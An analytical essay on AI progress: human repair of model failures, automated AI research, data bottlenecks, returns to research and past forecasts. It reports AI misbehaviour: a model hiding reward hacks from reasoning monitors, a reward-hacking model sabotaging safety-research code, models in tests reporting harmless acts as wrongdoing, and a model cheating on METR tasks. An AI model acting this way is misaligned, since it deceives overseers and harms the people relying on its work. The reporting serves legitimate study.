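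Outsiders don't know what changed in the training. The foundation had published 25 of the games, and a computer can check whether a game has been won, so a developer could have built thousands of similar games and trained models on them. The models would then have improved because people knew about a weakness and trained them on that type of task. Even then, what the models learned carried over to games with new rules, which fixing failures one at a time would not achieve.

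One competition entry gives some support to the other explanation, that most of the gains came from better general models. Tufa Labs ran an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights and let it write its own code while it played. According to ARC Prize, the team reported that its gains came from better base models and from using images as well as text, and that its hand-built tools made the results worse. This fits Sutton's view that general methods eventually outperform hand-built ones.

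But doing well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles still doesn't guarantee success at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's list doesn't separate results by setup, and different setups may account for some of this gap, though surely not all.

The games are also much tidier than most work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' warning that closed puzzles, in which the same action always has the same effect, don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. The same models can be uneven at other tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first and played a toy piano perfectly, but none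 of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes.

Most of these failures happened because the robot couldn't grasp objects reliably. When a model did succeed in putting a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms. Better grasping might therefore fix laundry, dishes and boxes together. When chores fail for the same reason, a list of them overstates the repair work, and engineers can find out whether they share a cause only by examining the failures.

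### Repairs that hide a failure

Sometimes a repair removes only the sign by which people recognised a failure, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Figures for the run appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

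During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

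In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google noticed the problem because it also had evidence from the solutions. A developer that used the same sign to grade a behaviour and to check the fix would have missed it.

Bad lessons can also carry over. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research let a model learn to cheat in real coding environments. It then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. When the team asked it to help with the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those environments prevented most of the other misbehavior, although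 the model went on cheating. The effect of cheating on the model's other behavior depended on what the cheating meant in context, which a grader that scores only the result can't control.

Scores on coding tests can also overstate the quality of the work, though less dramatically. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go in, to review 296 fixes written by AI. The fixes were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports that OpenAI later found to have many faulty tests. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and they accepted only 68% of the fixes that human programmers had originally contributed. Even after adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that passed the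 tests. Some fixes broke other code or didn't properly solve the problem, while others worked but didn't meet the project's standards.

An earlier METR study, from 2025, found a wider gap with a weaker model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from large open-source projects, but none of the passing solutions was ready to merge. Making them ready would have taken a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand. So the models had done useful work, and training them to pass tests had carried over to some of what maintainers want, but not to things like documentation and style.

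The models in the 2026 study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also gave the tested models no chance to revise a fix after a review, which human contributors normally get. Some of the rejected fixes might have needed only one more round of comments, but a maintainer would still have had to write those comments.

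## Whether AI systems can do the fixing themselves

If models could comment on a faulty fix as well as a human maintainer does, the comments wouldn't have to come from a person. If they could run the whole repair cycle, the refinement people do now would become another use of computing power, as when the developer in the earlier example used spare compute to write tasks. But the cycle consists of finding a failure, writing tasks that target it, grading attempts, running experiments and choosing what to work on next, and models are much better at some of these steps than at others.

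### Constitutional AI and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers started replacing people in this cycle years ago. InstructGPT's training had relied on contractors to rank outputs. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model do this instead, but only to make a chatbot harmless. The model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. After training on the rewritten answers, the model compared pairs of answers against the principles. About 183,000 of these comparisons replaced human judgements of harm in the reinforcement learning stage.

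The researchers still wrote the principles, and people wrote about 42,000 of the provocative prompts. The model also learned which answers were helpful from about 135,000 human comparisons.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it had trained further using only RL, without human examples of reasoning. The model practiced on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, and a program checked its final answer or ran its code against tests. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps.

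People had still written much of the pretraining text, and the method needed problems that came with answers or tests. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as graders because it had found them prone to reward hacking. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the main R1 model, DeepSeek added a first stage of training on thousands of readable examples. In both projects, people defined success once, and a model or program then applied that definition many thousands of times.

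### Finding failures and writing tasks

Models are already useful for finding faults in software. Anthropic checked past changes to its code and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

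But faults in a model's behaviour, like the pop-up window that closed when a user dragged the mouse too far, are often harder to notice than a crash. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a tool for finding such faults. One model holds long conversations with another, and a third scores the transcripts. In these tests, some models tried to report a company's wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Researchers had written 111 starting instructions for the tests, so people still chose roughly where to look.

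Models can also write tasks, most easily when a program can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, models improved at mathematics by practising on code puzzles they had written themselves, and running the code gave the correct answers. A model got no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solved, and otherwise got more reward for harder puzzles. The puzzles could therefore get harder as the model improved, whereas DAPO's sorting program could only choose among existing problems.

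Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) did something similar with real software in *SWE-smith*. They used models and simple programs to insert bugs into 128 open-source projects, and kept those that made the projects' existing tests fail. This produced about 50,000 tasks. They then trained a model with 32 billion weights on a stronger model's successful attempts at some of these tasks, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. But human programmers had written the projects and most of what the tests checked, and few other kinds of work have thousands of ready-made tests.

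OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without help. Some of the rates in the table come from the November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, and the others were relayed by a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
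| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

Building environments is the core of human refinement, and OpenAI's agents succeed at it only 29% of the time. They can still save a lot of work, but somebody has to recognise the failures. OpenAI warns that staff may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, so these rates don't measure ability alone.

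### Grading and running experiments

Models now do much of the checking, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic also use models to judge whether their agents succeeded at employees' tasks. If these models miss faults that a maintainer would notice, the companies' measured success rates are too high.

Models can be extremely good at running experiments when the goal is fixed and the score is clear. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how slow the original program was and doesn't carry over to real training runs.

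Anthropic's Claude agents have also run a research project on how to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgements. Researchers measured the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

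Spending more on AI agents doesn't always bring further gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun contest. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. They probably used up the easy improvements quickly and were much worse at finding harder ones.

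Everyday research falls between these cases. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that more than half of the successes on these longer tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

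### Choosing what to work on

People still make most of the choices about what to work on. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and those working on post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

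Anthropic tested models on a smaller choice, what to do next in a research session. It found 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, then had models suggest a next step. A judge model, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A model can therefore give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but letting it make every decision would make many sessions worse.

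*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a harder test by a Princeton-based team, which gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing their approach. They also left more than half of the API budget unspent.

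The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, it suggests that an agent can receive a correct diagnosis of the problems in its work and fail to act on it.

Two mathematical results from November 2026 show that a model may need little steering once somebody has chosen a problem. The first is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude's approach until, he says, the model "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

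The second is a fast algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points in a network. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

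This kind of steering happens while people use a finished model, so it isn't human refinement. In both cases, the question was precise and a proof would settle it. The Princeton agents had to decide which results were worth having, as a developer does when choosing which of a model's failures to fix.

Anthropic argues that automation can speed up progress greatly even if models never learn to choose well. It thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is very good at this work. But the steps that people keep will limit the speedup. Suppose a repair takes ten days, and people spend two of them choosing the failure and checking the result. If models do the other eight days' work ten times as fast, the repair still takes 2.8 days, which is only about 3.6 times as fast overall. At Anthropic, Claude already writes code faster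 than people can review it.

### Reed's argument that practice requires the real world

Even if models take over AI research completely, they might become much better only at AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automated research won't quickly produce systems that are superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

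Reed's first premise is that skill needs practice. Models can outscore law graduates on the bar exam yet lose at tic-tac-toe, which suggests they learn what they practise instead of drawing on one general intelligence. Reed also cites Mechanize's account of an engineer spending a week on one failure. Evidence on whether training in one skill improves others supports this premise for some skills, such as logic puzzles and questions about tables, but much less for mathematics and code. Reed accepts that RL may generalise better than this, but thinks developers would have shown it by now if it did.

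The second premise is that most of the data needed for practice doesn't exist. People have written a great deal about negotiating, fundraising and running companies, but they have left few step-by-step records of doing so. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. If the premise is right, a learner that needs less data wouldn't solve the problem, because it still can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

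Third, Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap. AI researchers working inside a data centre couldn't be sure that a simulated task rewarded the right thing. Reed cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that pass the tests. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, so no simulator can predict exactly how customers will respond to a new product before it goes on sale. Reed calls this last point speculative.

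Reed concludes from these premises that broad ability requires putting models to work throughout the economy, which will be slow and expensive. The premise about simulation is strongest for jobs that depend on other people's reactions, such as politics or sales, and weaker for much ordinary work. For example, a developer can invent a sales workbook and know exactly what the revenue table should contain, although knowing which table a particular manager would find useful is harder.

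Developers can also get real data before they deploy a model widely. They already pay lawyers, bankers and doctors to record their work. Reed's argument is therefore better evidence that models need information from the world than that they need wide deployment to get it.

### Replies on learning and transfer

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that automated researchers could first invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, so nobody would need to collect millions of examples of every job. Developers would then gather the data. A thousand people in each occupation recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience.

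Davidson distinguishes between a trained model and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can learn either game. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved for a very different life, yet people can use it to learn physics. So a learning method developed on digital tasks might work well for jobs that played no part in its development.

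Reed objects that researchers couldn't tell which of several methods was best without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Davidson would develop a method on a few digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as a large online game, specialist accounting software and an old government computer system. A few real-world tasks would provide a further check.

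This is a reasonable test, and it weakens Reed's strongest conclusion, that researchers in a data centre couldn't find such a method. But Davidson's examples are all methods that turned out to transfer. Many methods that work on one kind of problem are never useful for another, and we hear much less about them. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator for each game, and Reed says most jobs lack one.

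Reed and Davidson disagree less about learning after deployment than they seem to, because both expect models to need real-world data. A model that learned on the job wouldn't need separate preparation for each laboratory, but it would still have to learn from the real laboratory. Davidson thinks that in competitive industries, models could learn most work within about a year of a rapid improvement in AI research, while Reed expects the process to be long and difficult.

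The speed depends partly on whether companies share their data. Many now want AI developers to promise not to train on it, because the data gives the companies an advantage over competitors. Davidson suggests that a developer could train a separate model for each company, although this would be slower than pooling the data.

Davidson also thinks data could slow automated AI research in two ways. Current models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of pages about it. A new invention would have no such literature, so the model that invented it might be worse at using it. Better data would also be harder to make once models surpassed the experts who now supply it. Davidson expects these problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. He accepts, though, that if RL keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to build data for many parts of AI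 research before they can automate it. Reed made much the same point to the news site Transformer.

### When automated research speeds itself up

The argument for rapid acceleration is that better software makes AI systems that do research more capable or cheaper to run, and these systems then improve the software further. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

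The returns parameter, r, measures this. As Epoch AI defines it, doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency also doubles. If r is 2, it quadruples. In a simple version of the model:

software efficiency = (cumulative research effort)^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as efficient lets the developer run twice as many of them. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next ones take this long:

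| Returns (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires four times the cumulative effort. The AI researchers work only twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling requires only 41% more cumulative effort, so each one takes less time than the last. Research speeds itself up whenever r is above 1, even if the developer gets no more chips or people.

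Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. One method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so r is exactly 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, r would be about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3).

Past growth in research effort came from more chips for experiments as well as more researchers, so the threshold is harder to reach when the number of chips is fixed. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, if compute accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of research inputs, the effective return falls to about a third of the original estimate, which is below 1. Forethought considers the same obstacle in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, along with the months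 it takes to train each new model, and thinks plausible workarounds exist for both.

The threshold of 1 applies when AI does all the research. For today's mix of people and models, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index must raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They assume that multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. Those points must then make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive for each point.

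Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point, based on Anthropic employees' impression that Claude had made them four times as productive, spread over a 16-point rise in model scores. That would put current progress below the threshold. But if software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it.

The fourfold estimate is probably too high, as Anthropic says. Another rough estimate comes from OpenAI's November survey, in which the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, those agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). Over the same 16 points, that would be only about 3% a point, well below either threshold. But the researchers may have assumed they could fall back on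 older agents, in which case the full benefit would be larger.

Models might accelerate only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad abilities that matter for most work. AI research could improve the narrow abilities and use them to speed itself up, while the broad ones improved slowly for lack of data, which is very close to what Reed expects.

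### Whether better software would need more chips

Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips also couldn't repeat past software progress if most of it came from methods like the Transformer, whose advantage Gundlach and colleagues found to grow with compute. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Davidson says that software progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r, which Davidson thinks could very plausibly prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

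Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas. The usual assumption is that capability depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T:

capability = A × T

An extreme scale-dependent version is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, better algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support. Suppose T is 10. Improving A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the developer then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400, because the extra compute also lets the developer use more of the improvement in algorithms.

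But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. Developers had little reason to look for the best methods for a fixed amount of compute, and if compute had stayed scarce, they couldn't have tested methods that work only at large scale. If they are right, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for different improvements and find plenty, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

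The NanoGPT speedrun offers a little evidence for this, since contestants have kept finding efficiency gains without extra chips. Their progress is slower than most estimates of the industry's, but far fewer people are working on the speedrun. Ho is more doubtful and asks why, if large gains that need no extra training compute are easy to find, researchers haven't already found them.

Ho sees one possible way around the limit. Gains from better data may depend less on scale, so automated researchers might keep making progress just by building better RL environments. But building these environments is the most labour-intensive part of human refinement, and OpenAI's agents still fail at it most of the time.

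## How fast each view expects progress to be

If agents stay bad at building environments, the pace of progress will depend on how quickly developers can add chips and skilled people. Someone who thinks chips matter most should then expect a different rate of progress over the decade from someone who thinks people matter most. Both sides have made forecasts that are now old enough to check.

### If computing power sets the pace

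Comparing forecasts requires a measure that works for models from different years, such as METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs a model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

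A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

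From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen if compute then grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute (C) times software efficiency (A), and that software improves according to a standard economic model of research:

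dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

t is time, dA/dt is the speed at which software efficiency rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling that compute doubles the speed of improvement. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software gets better.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

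growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. In logarithms, the top grows λ times as fast as E, and the bottom grows β times as fast as A. So in the long run:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If software grows faster than this rate, the denominator outgrows the numerator and software growth slows. If software grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. The steady rate of software progress is therefore proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the rate of software progress. The ratio λ/β plays the same role as the returns parameter r in the earlier discussion of automated research, except that here chips are the only input to research.

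Whitfill and his co-authors cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. They also estimate that the horizon grows as effective compute to the power of 0.454, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The table combines these numbers, assuming that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

| | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 2× a year |
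|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | 3.7× a year | 1.9× a year |
| Growth in effective compute | 15× a year | 3.9× a year |
| Time for the horizon to double | 6.8 months | 13.6 months |

The first column is very close to the historical seven months, which is mildly encouraging because the inputs come from different data. The power of 0.454 is based on only two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size.

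Whitfill and colleagues based their projections on OpenAI's forecasts of its spending, which imply that its compute will grow much more slowly from about 2028. A model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the compute growth they need happens before the slowdown. There is weak evidence in the data that each extra unit of compute helps less as models grow. If so, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

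The model leaves out researchers, whether human or AI, so it rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption. Adding human researchers changes little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

This view would be hard to defend if compute growth slowed and horizons were still doubling at the old pace a couple of years later, or if developers kept adding compute as before and horizons stalled because there weren't enough good tasks.

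### If people have to repair one failure at a time

If repairs carry over only to very similar tasks, the pace of progress depends on how fast people can make more repairs. In the earlier model with a million kinds of failure, making ten times as many repairs removes another 16 percentage points of failures.

| Growth in total repairs | Time until there are ten times as many | Failures removed each year |
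|---|---|---|
| 1.7× a year | 4.3 years | 3.7 points |
| 3.4× a year | 1.9 years | 8.5 points |
| 10× a year | 1 year | 16 points |

Mercor's revenue has been growing at about the rate in the middle row. Hiring alone couldn't sustain that rate for long. If each person kept making repairs at the same rate, Mercor would have to go from 30,000 contractors to about 4 million in four years. Even at the first row's 70% a year, the workforce would have to grow about 200-fold in a decade.

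This view implies slow, fairly steady progress on average, with large differences between fields. Coding would stay ahead because it has many paying customers and ready-made tests. Work that few people know how to grade would lag, and the supply of skilled people would limit the overall pace.

The clearest evidence against this view would be models getting much better at work nobody had made tasks for. If a developer bought far more chips but hardly any new tasks, and its models still improved broadly, that would also be evidence against it.

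### A pipeline for every job

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) names only two recent algorithmic changes with a massive impact: RL on checkable answers and midtraining. Millidge considers both heavily dependent on data, and sees the effort of making all this data as a reason to expect AGI later.

One reply accepts most of this but is much more optimistic about automation. AI companies have built a huge pipeline that finds valuable skills models lack, makes training material for them, and includes it in the next big training run. The companies could keep doing this until models can do most jobs, perhaps within a decade or so, and then train them for new jobs as these appear. The models would still need far more data than a person to learn anything, but an employer wouldn't care how many examples a model had needed to learn bookkeeping.

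The same reply gives reasons progress could be faster. After enough varied training, models might start to learn new tasks from a few examples, as people do. Claude, for instance, got better at playing Pokémon, apparently without any training on the game. AI systems are also taking over parts of the pipeline. If current methods prove inadequate, faster AI research might produce better ones within a few years instead of decades.

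It lacks an estimate of the cost. If there are 1,000 occupations and each needs 10,000 tasks, both of which are guesses, the 10 million tasks would cost $2 billion to $20 billion at the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each. For comparison, OpenAI alone expected to spend $19 billion on training in 2026. If each task took an engineer a week, as at Mechanize, the work would occupy about 20,000 engineers for ten years, which is a lot of skilled people but a number that a large industry could find.

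The answer changes greatly if an occupation is too broad a unit. If accounting differs so much between companies that models need separate tasks for 100 kinds of it, and other jobs are similar, the pipeline needs 2 million engineers. Patel's example of a biologist whose laboratory prepares slides in its own way suggests that some jobs do vary this much. The industrial version of human refinement can therefore work even if training on law doesn't help models with plumbing, but only if training on one law firm's work helps them with another's.

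The best evidence comes from software, because developers have put more work into it than into any other field. If models still couldn't do complete software jobs after several more years of heavy spending, their prospects in other fields would be poor. So far, the trend supports the pipeline view, since OpenAI's agents complete a growing share of long research tasks alone. But those tasks would take a person a working day at most, which is much less work than a complete job.

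### If models run the pipeline

If models could write, check and repair tasks as well as people can, a shortage of people would no longer limit the number of repairs. That number could then grow with the compute available for making them, conceivably tenfold in a year. Progress would keep accelerating without more chips only if the gains from each improvement also exceeded the feedback threshold.

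Tom Davidson of Forethought would say such an acceleration starts when a developer could make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He guesses that by then, using both together might be about ten times as productive as using people alone, because each is good at things the other does badly.

Davidson expects a shortage of good data to slow this acceleration without stopping it. For example, every step might take 50% longer. The first four doublings of software efficiency in the earlier example with r = 2 would then take 18, 12.7, 9 and 6.4 months, or nearly four years in total instead of about two and a half. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

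The forecast of rapid acceleration would look wrong if agents became good at building environments and running experiments but new models didn't improve any faster. Something else, perhaps chips or information from the real world, would then be limiting progress. Agents still usually fail at building environments, so this test is some way off.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The most detailed compute-based forecast was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast effective compute was growing. She concluded that AGI would most likely arrive around the 2050s.

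The blog Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but assumed that software efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, while the later estimate is about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needed 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020, reaching it would take about 22 years of constant growth at the first rate and 12 at the second.

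Cotra had relied mainly on a study in which image classifiers needed 44 times less compute by 2019 to match AlexNet, the 2012 network. But AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then, and efficiency improves faster on hard targets, as Erdil and Besiroglu also found for images. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the forecast had received the least attention.

In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model that included AI speeding up its own development, with a median date of 2043. When a later analyst put the newer growth rates into it, the date moved to 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can check that estimate until someone builds AGI. The part of the model we can check did well at forecasting chips and spending, but it also shows the risk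 of ignoring software. Like other estimates of software progress, it doesn't show how much people contributed by fixing failures.

In a more recent compute-based forecast, from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL made up a sizeable share of compute and developers could no longer scale it up cheaply. Ord had made a similar argument.

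METR's data can't show whether the slowdown has begun, because the tasks have become too easy for the latest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks in January, but the latest models could already do most of the new set. In February, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Since May, METR has warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

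According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Cheating makes horizons even harder to measure. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts: 11 hours if counted as failures, 71 hours if excluded, and over 270 hours if counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

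A related measure, the time horizon for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning, shows no slowdown. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model OpenAI released in September 2026 and put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the bottom of the full range, 8 minutes, exceeds the forecast for 2028. Longer written reasoning can't explain this result. Better pretraining might, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had started falling quickly that year, but the test doesn't isolate the cause.

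The sceptical *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 2025) made unusually specific predictions. Language models would be good at problems close to their training data and would consistently fail elsewhere. GPT-5 would be a smaller step than GPT-4.5 had been, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements. RL would not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check. Models would become useful tools but would not produce innovations by themselves.

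Some of this held up well. GPT-5 was not a vastly larger model, since OpenAI reportedly built it on the same base as GPT-4o. Ruthenis also suspected that METR's tasks were too tidy to represent real work, and METR says they are much cleaner than most paid work.

Ruthenis's predictions about mathematics and innovation failed. Ruthenis thought longer reasoning probably wouldn't solve mathematics and doubted that it would transform even fields with checkable answers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the new network algorithm, both from November 2026, are strong evidence against this. Ruthenis did acknowledge in the essay that solving mathematics might invalidate its other predictions.

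The prediction about pretraining is harder to judge because Ruthenis used the names GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 for models trained with about 1,000 and 10,000 times more compute, and OpenAI has used them for other models. The mathematics results don't refute the claim that RL generalises poorly, because mathematics is easy to check.

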